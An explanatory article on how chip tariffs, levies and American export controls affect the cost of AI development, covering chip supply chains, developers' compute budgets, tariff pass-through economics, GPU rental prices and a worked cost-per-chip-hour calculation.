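# Chip levies and export controls and their effect on the cost of AI development

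## Chips and the cost of building AI

Chip levies raise the price of advanced semiconductors, and export controls restrict who may have them. Both affect the cost of developing artificial intelligence (AI), because companies train and run AI on these chips. A levy is any compulsory charge on chips or computing, whether a tariff, a tax, or a share of a seller's receipts. An export control bars a company from shipping a product, or letting certain customers use it, without a government licence. The United States has used both heavily. It restricted the export of AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2026 it put a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips, exempting those bound for American data centres. It has also agreed to let the chip designer Nvidia sell one of its stronger chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Other measures,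 including taxes on computing power itself and limits on the size of the largest training runs, have only been proposed.

The effect of chip levies and export controls on the cost of AI depends first on chips' share of that cost. Chips make up about half the cost of a data centre and perhaps a quarter of an AI company's whole budget. These figures come from a small number of sources, some of which have a stake in what the figures show.

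### From a chip design to a rented hour

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Engineers measure it in operations (single additions or multiplications) or in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips optimised for the arithmetic of AI, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers.

Only a few firms design leading-edge accelerators. Nvidia sells graphics processors (GPUs) such as the H100 and H200, and AMD sells a rival line. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, with help from the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses all four families, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

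Nvidia and AMD own no factories for these chips. They send their designs mostly to TSMC in Taiwan, which etches the circuits onto silicon. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, puts Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced capacity for making logic chips, which process data rather than store it, at 92 per cent in *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026). An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of fast memory placed right beside the processor and made mostly by South Korean firms. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package, which requires different machines and involves a separate wait.

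Packaging and memory, rather than processors, limited the output of AI chips in 2025, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. High-bandwidth memory rose from 52 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components at the start of 2024 to 63 per cent by the spring of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Components are still a small part of a chip's price. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that an H100 costs roughly $5,300 to make, and chips of this class sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The investment firm Bernstein, whose estimates appear in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, estimated that foundries and memory makers each receive only 3 to 4 per cent of what a data centre costs to build. Most of the money from chip sales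 stays with the designer, and CCIA gives Nvidia's gross margin in its 2025 financial year as 75 per cent. A seller with a margin that wide could absorb part of a tariff instead of adding all of it to the price. The share of a tariff that shows up in the price the buyer pays is called pass-through.

The finished accelerators go into servers, typically eight to a machine, alongside ordinary processors, memory and networking gear. Newer designs fill a whole rack. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, reported on a study by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and the consultancy Deloitte that took apart a leading AI rack on paper and counted more than 4,500 packaged chips in it. The United States does little of this assembly. It imports more than 95 per cent of its servers, by CCIA's reading of the census figures, and in 2025 Taiwan shipped it $86 billion worth and Mexico $80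 billion. (CCIA also repeats a claim by Taiwan's economics ministry that Taiwan makes every AI server sold under an American brand. That is hard to square with the Mexican figure unless the ministry counts Taiwanese firms' plants in Mexico.)

The companies that use AI servers usually don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and a few others. Google and Meta own large fleets, which their AI laboratories share with the rest of the business. So a levy on chips often falls on a cloud company and reaches the AI developer only indirectly, through the price of a chip-hour.

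A rough calculation shows where that price comes from. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives about $450,000 for a server with eight H200s, or $56,250 per accelerator, including its share of the server. Cottier and colleagues add 23 per cent for the network that links the servers, bringing the total to about $69,000. Their method charges roughly 32 per cent of the hardware's value for each year of running, because newer chips make older ones obsolete. That is $22,000 a year, or about $2.50 an hour, before electricity, the building and the rental company's profit. Large customers get discounts on the hardware, so the cost to a big cloud company is probably lower. The result is within the range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume for renting a chip of this kind.

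Scarcity can push the price well above that. Anthropic secured $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that this capacity was much more expensive than what it buys under multi-year contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. The company blamed this spending for most of its swing from an operating profit to an operating loss. Meanwhile, the computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing about 2.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate.

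### Total processing performance

American export rules need a single number for how powerful a chip is, but a count of operations per second is not enough. A chip can work with 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers, and it processes the shorter, less precise ones faster. A manufacturer could therefore quote very different speeds for the same chip.

Total processing performance (TPP) gets round this by multiplying the two quantities:

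TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the operation in bits

The H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,824, usually rounded to 16,000. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is the same. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,000. The V100, from 2018, has a TPP of 2,000.

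The H200 has more memory than the H100, which makes it better for many tasks, especially serving users, but TPP does not reflect this. TPP also leaves out how fast chips exchange data with each other. Denain and Wu note that the H800, a variant of the H100, has the same peak speed but weaker connections, so they assume developers get less out of it. No chip runs near its peak speed for long, and Denain and Wu assume that the main phase of training uses between 15 and 35 per cent of peak speed.

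Officials nonetheless use TPP to measure chip shipments. A 2023 rule simplified 3A090, the main entry for AI chips on the US control list (Federal Register, 2023). Companies applying for a licence to export these chips must state the shipment's total TPP, according to CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the regulations. TPP can also be used to set quotas. *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), allowed an exporter to send one customer up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. The exception was part of the January 2025 Diffusion Rule, which BIS said a few months later it would not enforce, so the figure mainly illustrates how such a quota works.

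### What a developer spends on compute

An AI company uses compute for three things: the final training run that produces a model, the research and experiments that come before it, and the service of users once the model is out, which engineers call inference. Public discussion tends to fix on the final run because it is the easiest to estimate. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

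An H100 at 25 per cent utilisation performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 11 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips for nearly three weeks. The run costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour, $17 million at $1.50 and $34 million at $3.00. This variation is one reason to treat published training costs as rough.

The standard history of these costs is the 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI. They studied 45 models, released by the end of 2023, that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. For each model, they estimated how much of the hardware's value the final training run used up and added the cost of electricity. This total grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1, and on that trend the largest run would pass $1 billion by 2027. They put OpenAI's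 GPT-4 at $40 million, while buying the hardware outright would have cost $800 million. Claims about the "cost of training" can refer to either kind of figure. The growth rate is more reliable than the estimates for single models, which Cottier and colleagues think are good only to within a factor of three or four, and worse for models trained on Google's chips.

One study estimated the full cost of developing four AI models, including staff. Hardware made up 47 to 65 per cent of the total, researchers and engineers 29 to 49 per cent, and energy 2 to 6 per cent.

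Later evidence suggests that final training runs use a smaller share of compute than earlier estimates assumed. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the total compute behind a model was between 1.2 and 4 times that of its final run. Denain and Wu looked at companies' actual spending on compute for research and development, and found that final runs of released models took 9.6 per cent of it at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. (Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that published accounts when they listed in Hong Kong.) Part of the gap arises because Denain and Wu also count basic research and models that were never released. The exact shares are uncertain because the data cover only three companies and the error bars are wide. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without one family of models. Still, a charge on chips applies to all of this compute,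 whereas a limit on final training runs would directly affect perhaps a tenth or a fifth of it.

The evidence for 2026 is much better because Anthropic filed a prospectus in October ahead of selling shares to the public. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware estimates from the filing that at most 27 per cent of this went on serving paying customers and at least 66 per cent on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Free access accounts for the rest. The mix varies a good deal between firms, as OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI.

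The percentages are compute's share of each developer's total budget, calculated from the figures in these sources. Anthropic's totals come from the revenue and operating losses in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* and The Tribune's report, and its 2025 compute bill comes from the growth rate in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The figures for the Chinese companies come from Epoch AI's breakdown of their accounts.

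| Company and period | Operating costs | Compute | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–September 2025 | $7.7bn | $4.4bn | 57% | The Tribune, Financial Express |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $17.0bn | $8.95bn | 53% | Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.5bn | $9.9bn | 56% | The Tribune |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $314m | $180m | 57% | Epoch AI |
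| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $312m | $192m | 62% | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025, which rest on press reports, imply a share of 70 per cent. That now looks too high. They put the year's costs at $9.7 billion, but the company's filing implies costs of $7.7 billion by the end of September, which would leave an implausibly small sum for the final quarter. In the latest quarter, a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme lowers the share, which would otherwise be 64 per cent.

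OpenAI has not published accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports second-hand that a leaked statement put OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. This implies that it spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025, which is also half of the leaked total. The two estimates may agree partly by chance, because not all of the payments to Microsoft are for compute.

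### What a data centre costs

A developer's compute bill covers chips, buildings, power, cooling, networks and the cloud company's profit. Estimates of the share that goes to chips differ.

The two figures that come up most often in the American tariff debate are 54 cents and 78 cents of each dollar. The lower one comes from *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. CSIS starts from estimates by the consultancy McKinsey, in which servers make up 52 per cent of a data centre's capital cost, storage 12 per cent and networking 1.5 per cent. It leaves out networking and counts only the chips in the servers and storage. Chips are 81 to 87 per cent of a server's value, which yields 45 cents of each dollar of capital cost, and about 80 per cent of the value of storage, which yields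 another 9.

CCIA's figure of 78 per cent covers 2024 spending on whole machines: 61 per cent for servers, 10 per cent for networking and 6.5 per cent for storage. It comes from a different firm, IoT Analytics.

The gap of 24 points therefore has two causes of about equal size. About 12 points come from the choice of data. McKinsey's shares for the same three kinds of equipment add up to 65.5 per cent, and IoT Analytics puts servers 9 points higher than McKinsey, networking 8.5 points higher and storage 5.5 points lower. The other 12 or so come from the cases, boards, power supplies and network gear that CSIS excludes. Applying CSIS's chip ratios to CCIA's server and storage shares puts chips at about 58 per cent.

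A tariff charged only on chips imported separately would have a small taxable base, because most chips arrive inside servers. If the tariff applied to the full value of every imported server, the base would be close to CCIA's figure, minus whatever is made domestically.

Both numbers also come from work backed by industry. CCIA, whose members would pay a good part of any such tariff, funded the CSIS brief. The SIA, which represents the chip industry, produced the study with Deloitte that found chips account for more than half of the capital cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 servers provides an outside check. Such a facility needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, and servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of owning it. If 87 per cent of a server's value is chips, the chip share is 52 per cent. So the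 claim that chips are about half the cost of a data centre seems safe, even though it first came from industry-backed work.

If compute is 55 per cent of a developer's costs and chips are about half the cost of compute, then about 28 cents of each dollar the developer spends goes toward chips. The share is probably somewhat lower for a developer that rents compute, because its rent also includes the cloud provider's profit.

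### Price, quantity and conditions of use

Governments can act on this chain by changing the price of chips, limiting their quantity, or setting conditions on their use. Tariffs, taxes and claims on a share of sales affect the price, but buyers may still get the chip if they think it is worth the money. Export controls mostly limit quantity. A developer who cannot get a licensed chip may buy a weaker one, rent one in another country or pay a smuggler, and customs records don't show the extra cost. Conditions of use govern who may run a chip, where, and for what purpose. They include rules on remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network.

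Actual measures combine different policy tools. The January 2026 tariff puts a charge on imported chips, but an importer who puts them in an American data centre pays no tariff, so the measure also encourages that use. H200 sales to China require a licence and are subject to a charge.

The measures also have different aims, which sometimes conflict. A government that wants revenue needs buyers to keep buying foreign chips, while one that wants reshoring, the return of chip production to its own territory, needs them to stop. The American share of world chipmaking capacity fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to 10 per cent in 2022, according to CSIS, and a tariff is meant to help reverse that by making imports more expensive. But an American factory takes more than three years on average to go from permits to first production. CSIS concludes that a broad tariff would add cost for most of this decade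 without getting factories running any sooner, and proposes a five-year exemption for data centres.

Export controls stem from rivalry with China and are meant to raise costs for Chinese developers. BIS cited national security and foreign policy as the grounds for the Diffusion Rule, as the government had for the earlier controls. People who propose taxing compute, or the units of text that an AI service processes, often hope to slow the replacement of workers or to pay for its consequences. Advocates of limits on large training runs are concerned with safety, and they see chips as a useful point of control because so few firms make them.

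A measure can serve one of these aims at the expense of another. For example, when the US government takes a quarter of the price of each H200 bound for China, its revenue rises with the number of chips Chinese developers receive.

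## How a charge on chips reaches the price of computing

A 25 per cent levy on chips need not raise their price by 25 per cent, since the seller may absorb part of it. Economists call this division of the burden between buyers and sellers the levy's incidence. The levy's effect on the price can shrink or grow at each sale between the chip designer and the AI developer.

### Buyers, sellers and the shape of demand

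In a competitive market, pass-through depends on how strongly each side responds to price. The elasticity of demand, εD, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply, εS, is the percentage by which output rises when sellers receive 1 per cent more. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, give the standard result, which dates from the 1870s:

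pass-through = εS ÷ (εS + εD)

The side of a market that responds less to price bears more of a small tax. With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 1, buyers bear two thirds of the tax and sellers one third.

Buyers and sellers share the burden of a chip tax the same way whichever of them sends the money to the government, because buyers who owe the tax offer that much less and sellers who owe it ask that much more. A tariff that a cloud company pays at customs can therefore reduce Nvidia's revenue, and a share of sales that Nvidia pays to the Treasury can raise its customers' bills.

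Nvidia has rivals, but its margins look more like a monopolist's than a competitive firm's. A monopolist's pass-through also depends on the shape of the demand curve. If each extra chip costs the same to make, Weyl and Fabinger's formula gives two simple cases:

linear demand: pass-through = 1/2

constant-elasticity demand: pass-through = εD ÷ (εD − 1)

If demand is a straight line, customers become more sensitive to price as it rises, so the monopolist raises the price by only half the tax. If the elasticity of demand is constant, the monopolist applies the same percentage markup to the tax as to its other costs. At an elasticity of 2, a $1 tax raises the price by $2. In both cases, buyers and the seller together lose more than the government collects, because the monopolist was already selling fewer chips than a competitive industry would.

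These formulas describe a fixed sum per chip. A tariff is a percentage of the import price, which makes a large difference when the seller's margin is wide. Suppose a monopolist faces a 25 per cent tariff, the buyer pays P in total, and each chip costs c to make. The profit on each chip is P ÷ 1.25 − c, which equals (P − 1.25c) ÷ 1.25. The monopolist therefore sets P as though there were no tariff and each chip cost 25 per cent more to make.

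If a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, the tariff acts like an extra $6.25 of cost. The buyer's price rises by half of that, to about $103, if demand is linear, but to $125 if demand has constant elasticity. The same tariff can therefore raise the price by about 3 per cent or by 25 per cent, depending on the shape of the demand curve, which economists have usually considered hard to measure.

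Weyl and Fabinger think this pessimism is overdone and suggest looking at why customers value a product differently. Pass-through tends to be high for a niche product that some buyers value far more than others, and low for a product that saves everyone roughly the same sum. Accelerators have features of both. A leading AI laboratory may value one several times more highly than a university does, but customers who can switch to a chip from AMD or Google will pay only a limited premium for Nvidia's. That competition also moves pass-through back towards the competitive result. If demand is linear and the industry sits halfway between monopoly and perfect competition on Weyl and Fabinger's scale, pass-through of a fixed tax is two thirds.

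### When the number of chips is fixed

This assumes that the seller can change how much it sells, which shortages of memory and packaging made difficult in 2025 and 2026. If output cannot change at all, the elasticity of supply and pass-through are both zero.

Suppose the world's factories will make ten million accelerators this year whatever happens. The price settles where customers want exactly ten million. A levy that every country charges at the same rate doesn't make the chips more useful, so customers will still buy all ten million only if the price including the levy stays the same. The seller has to cut its own price by the full levy or leave chips unsold.

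Nvidia could afford to absorb a 25 per cent tariff. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If it cut its price so that a buyer who paid $100 before the tariff still paid $100 in total, it would receive $80. Its gross profit on each chip would fall by 27 per cent, but its gross margin would be about 68 per cent, still higher than most manufacturers earn.

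A levy in only one country works differently, because the seller can ship chips elsewhere. Let t be the levy per chip. Let H be the number of chips that buyers in the taxing country give up when their price rises by a dollar, and R the same number for the rest of the world. Total sales cannot change, so the chips that one group gives up must go to the other. That condition gives:

rise in the taxing country's price = t × R ÷ (H + R)

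fall in the price elsewhere = t × H ÷ (H + R)

If the taxing country accounts for three quarters of the change in world chip demand when prices change, its buyers pay a quarter of the levy. On a levy of $10,000 a chip, they pay $2,500 more, and buyers elsewhere, including AI developers, pay $7,500 less at the seller's expense. Some chips therefore move abroad.

The country's share of the response equals its share of purchases only if buyers everywhere are equally sensitive to price. American AI laboratories may be less sensitive than most. If a country buys three quarters of the chips but its buyers respond half as strongly as foreign buyers, its share of the response is 60 per cent, and its buyers pay 40 per cent of the levy.

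Supply can reasonably be treated as fixed for about a year, but Nvidia plans further ahead. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in the two quarters to October 2026, mostly because of multi-year memory agreements in the later quarter. Tom's Hardware reports that $203 billion of the total falls in the next financial year. A levy that reduced what Nvidia receives for a chip would give it reason to commit to less. Later supply would then be smaller and prices higher, so buyers would bear a larger share of a lasting levy than of a brief one.

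The claim that a shortage protects the buyer is open to a serious objection, because it assumes that the seller already charges as much as the market will bear. If the seller charges less and rations its chips, customers would pay more rather than go without. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and the last customer in the queue values it at $45,000. That customer would still buy after a $7,500 levy, so the seller has no need to cut its price, and buyers pay the whole levy. The seller starts to bear part of it only when the levy exceeds the $15,000 gap.

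There is good evidence of rationing in the rental market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that cloud companies seldom change their on-demand prices, so when demand rises, the chips sell out before the price moves. In early 2026, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, half of the providers that SemiAnalysis approached for just 64 H100s or H200s had none left, and some customers were subletting parts of their clusters. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that helps customers find chips, so it has seen the shortage first-hand, but it also profits from interest in the shortage.

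It is harder to show that Nvidia itself rations chips. Server makers, which sit between Nvidia and many of its customers, raised their prices in early 2026 by much more than their costs had risen. This suggests that chips were priced below their value to buyers and that server makers took some of the difference, leaving less of it to absorb a levy.

A cloud company that pays the entire levy on its chips may not be able to pass it on to AI developers. If chips are in limited supply and rents are already as high as customers will pay, the company can't raise them to cover the levy. It has to accept a smaller profit, at least until the supply of rented chips changes. Developers could face higher rents later if the smaller profit leads cloud companies to buy fewer chips.

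### What the American tariffs did to prices

Economists have measured pass-through for the 2018–2019 and 2025 rounds of American tariffs. Their studies cover imports in general and provide little evidence on accelerators.

Mary Amiti of the New York Fed, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that American importers bore the earlier round of tariffs in full. KSL's *NY Fed report says Americans pay for almost all of Trump's tariffs* quotes their conclusion that "there was 100% pass-through from tariffs into import prices".

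The result for 2025 was nearly as strong. In *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?*, Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) used import data up to November, by which time the average American tariff had risen from 2.6 per cent to about 13 per cent. They put the American share of the burden at 94 per cent from January to August, 92 per cent in September and October, and 86 per cent in November. ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute in Washington, explains that the first figure means a 10 per cent tariff raised import prices by 9.4 per cent, while exporters' own prices fell by 0.6 per cent. The decline over the year may mean that exporters absorb more of the tariff as time passes, but three readings are too few to establish a trend.

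Shop prices rose much less. *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs* (Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez, 2025) uses daily prices at major American retailers to estimate a retail pass-through of 20 per cent by September 2025. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein) puts it at about 26 per cent, measured against goods that the tariffs affected less. A shop's price also covers wages, rent and transport, which a tariff doesn't directly raise, and retailers can absorb some of the cost. In the earlier trade war, American firms at first absorbed most of the tariffs, and retail prices rose late and only slightly, according to Pricing Lab's *Tariff Tracker*, which Cavallo's group publishes.

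The study by Amiti, Heise and Weinstein also shows that a tariff can raise the price of domestic goods. Of the increase in consumer prices, 64 per cent came directly from higher prices for foreign goods. The other 36 per cent came from American producers, who paid more for imported parts and raised their markups once foreign competitors became more expensive. This indirect effect took nine to twelve months to appear. Something similar could happen with accelerators, since owners of chips imported before a levy could charge more for them without having paid it.

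These results support high pass-through at the border for chips, and several forecasts take that view. CCIA assumes a figure close to 100 per cent. ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* predicts that firms will pass on much of the cost because American factories cannot replace imported chips quickly. In line with the elasticity formula, ABI Research's *Semiconductor Exemptions Limit "Pain" but Supply Chain Will Still Be Hit* (April 2025) predicted that server makers would raise prices in the United States, where customers had little choice, and absorb part of the cost abroad, where customers could turn to suppliers such as Lenovo and Huawei.

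But most of the goods in the tariff studies come from exporters who can sell elsewhere, so their supply to American buyers is elastic. American companies buy a far larger share of the world's accelerators than of its furniture, and the number of accelerators is close to fixed in the short run. Both differences point to lower pass-through for chips. The studies also measure how the burden is split between Americans and foreigners, but Nvidia, which sells chips made in Taiwan, is American. If Nvidia absorbed a tariff, the burden would still fall on an American company, though not on the developers who use its chips.

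### Memory, margins and rents in 2026

No levy of any size had reached the chips in American data centres by late 2026, because of the data centre exemption. A different cost shock did, and it gives some idea of what a levy might do.

SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of ordinary server memory were on course to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. ITIF puts the rise in memory chip prices at 90 per cent in that quarter alone. Server makers raised the prices of their AI machines by far more than the added cost, a pass-through rate above one, which the constant-elasticity formula predicts for a seller with market power. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centres because the machines had become too expensive. This kept chips off the rental market just as demand was surging. Both the reduced supply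 and the higher demand pushed up rents, so the increase in rents does not directly show the pass-through rate.

Nvidia's margin is also ambiguous evidence of whether the company absorbs higher costs or passes them on. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its margin to fall from 74.8 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent in the quarter after October 2026. If more expensive components are the reason, Nvidia may be absorbing the extra cost. On $100 of sales, absorbing an extra $3.30 of cost would reduce the margin to 71.5 per cent, but so would passing on an extra $4.60 dollar for dollar, because the same profit would be a smaller percentage of a higher price. A changing product mix could also account for some of the fall.

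The longest record of rents is for the H100. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the price of a one-year H100 contract as $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. The middle of the range then rose from $1.70 in October to $2.35 the following March, an increase of nearly 40 per cent, although most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling as newer chips arrived.

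Later figures depend heavily on which prices each index counts. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares advertised prices with an index of actual deals at smaller cloud companies. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) collects advertised prices from dozens of providers and separates on-demand chips from reserved ones.

| Measure of the H100's rental price | Date | Dollars per hour | Source |
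|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts, middle half of prices | October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | SemiAnalysis |
| One-year contracts, middle half of prices | April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| Index of deals | mid-October 2026 | 2.74 | EconoTimes |
| Advertised, median | mid-October 2026 | 3.53 | EconoTimes |
| Advertised, reserved, median | November 2026 | 3.26 | Sarı |
| Advertised, on demand, median | November 2026 | 3.92 | Sarı |

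Newer chips have become even more expensive to rent. Sarı's median for the most recent generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the mix of listings changed over that period. In late November, Nvidia's B200 had an implied rental price of $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Even reports that draw on the same data disagree. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures from the data company Ornn on how much GPU rents had risen since January 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases of 160 per cent for the H200 and 35 per cent for the H100, while a Russian report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143 and 54 per cent. The Russian report adds that rents for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23 per cent below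 their January level during the first quarter, when the one-year contract prices reported by SemiAnalysis were rising. Reliable measurement is only beginning. S&P Global Energy, which has long published reference prices for power and gas, introduced daily prices for rented GPUs in late 2026.

Chip rents can move by 35 per cent or more in a year, and one rent index may differ from another by a quarter. These variations would hide most of the effect of a 25 per cent levy, so estimating that effect requires adding up the components of a chip-hour's cost.

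### A worked chip-hour

The calculation spreads the price of the equipment over its life, adds running costs and divides by the hours in which someone uses the chip. A payment that recovers a purchase price over n years, with a return of r a year, is:

annual payment = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Suppose an accelerator, with its share of the server and network, costs $40,000, lasts four years and has to earn 10 per cent a year. Recovering that cost with the return takes about $12,620 a year. The accelerator's share of the building, with power and cooling equipment, costs $14,000 and lasts 15 years, which adds $1,840 a year at the same rate of return. Electricity and operations add $2,000, bringing the total to $16,460 a year. If a customer uses the chip 85 per cent of the time, or 7,446 hours a year, each hour of use costs about $2.21.

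These are illustrative inputs, but most of them survive a comparison with outside figures:

- Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from a company that rents out GPUs, puts a single H100 card at $25,000 to $35,000 before the server, so $40,000 is plausible for an H100 in a server. It is too low for an H200 at list price.
- The hardware makes up 74 per cent of the $54,000 total, close to CCIA's 78 per cent for computing equipment.
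- SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At Epoch AI's running cost of $0.9 billion a year for a gigawatt, that comes to about $1,900 a chip, and an H100 draws less power.
- Investors in independent data centres commonly expect returns of 11 to 19 per cent on their own money, according to CCIA. The projects also borrow, which usually costs less, so 10 per cent overall is reasonable and possibly a little low.

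If the buyer pays all of it, a 25 per cent levy raises the cost of the hardware from $40,000 to $50,000 and the annual payment on it by $3,155. The cost of a chip-hour rises by 19 per cent, to about $2.63. The increase is smaller than 25 per cent because the levy doesn't apply to the building, the electricity or the staff.

A developer's other costs dilute it further. If compute is 60 per cent of the cost of developing AI, near the top of the range in most of the companies' accounts, total cost rises by about 11.5 per cent. The whole chain fits on one line:

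rise in development cost = compute's share × hardware's share of the chip-hour × levy rate × pass-through

With the figures above, that is 0.60 × 0.77 × 0.25 × pass-through. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chip-hour before | Chip-hour after | Rise | Rise in development cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case, full pass-through | $2.21 | $2.63 | 19% | 11.5% |
| Hardware lasts six years | $1.75 | $2.06 | 18% | 10.6% |
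| Hardware costs $69,000 (H200 at list price, with network) | $3.44 | $4.17 | 21% | 12.8% |
| Levy covers only the chips, at 52% of capital cost | $2.21 | $2.51 | 13% | 8.1% |
| Buyer pays half the levy | $2.21 | $2.42 | 10% | 5.7% |
| Buyer pays a quarter of the levy | $2.21 | $2.32 | 5% | 2.9% |

The price and lifetime of the hardware strongly affect the cost of an hour of computing, but they barely change the percentage by which a levy raises that cost. That percentage depends much more on what the levy covers and how much of it is passed on to buyers. The share passed on is the less certain of the two.

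A levy that does not cover computing hardware has little effect on the price of computing. In April 2025, *Tariff Armageddon?* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) estimated that that month's tariffs would raise the cost of building data centres by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage but the total cost of running a GPU cloud by less than 2 per cent, because most GPU servers could enter duty-free. The effect is similar in the worked example, where the facility accounts for 11 per cent of the cost of a chip-hour, so an 8 per cent rise in the facility's cost adds about 0.9 per cent.

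The calculated cost of $2.21 an hour is also below the $2.74 deal index, which reflects what customers were paying in late 2026. That leaves the cloud company 53 cents an hour above its required return of 10 per cent. The levy adds 42 cents, so the company could absorb it on an H100 and still earn that return. Whether it would do so depends on how scarce chips remained, and the margin disappears if the hardware costs much more than $40,000.

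Timing also depends on contracts. SemiAnalysis reports that AI laboratories dominate the market for four- or five-year agreements. A developer with a fixed-price agreement would pay more because of a new levy only when it renewed or bought more capacity, unless the contract let the cloud company pass on new taxes. Developers on short-term contracts would pay more sooner.

### Converting cost into time

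Another way to judge a cost increase is to ask how long it takes for technical progress to cancel it. Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. If the amount they need falls g-fold each year, a rise of x in the price of compute disappears after this many years:

time = ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(g)

With x at 0.19 and g at 3, the delay is 0.16 years, or about two months. A developer that would have trained a model in January could train it for the same sum in March.

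The main uncertainty is the value of g. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. This gives a g of 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A 19 per cent increase causes a delay of three and a half months if g is 1.8, and a little over one month if g is 5.3.

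The formula assumes a fixed compute budget, which buys 16 per cent fewer chip-hours under the levy. A developer that can raise more money can avoid the delay by spending more. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs was already growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, ordinary budget growth covers a 19 per cent increase in the price of computing in about two and a half months.

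The formula also treats g as independent of the levy, which probably understates the delay. Researchers find more efficient methods partly by running experiments, which use most of a developer's research compute. If 16 per cent fewer chip-hours means fewer experiments, efficiency improves more slowly, and the delay lengthens for as long as the levy lasts.

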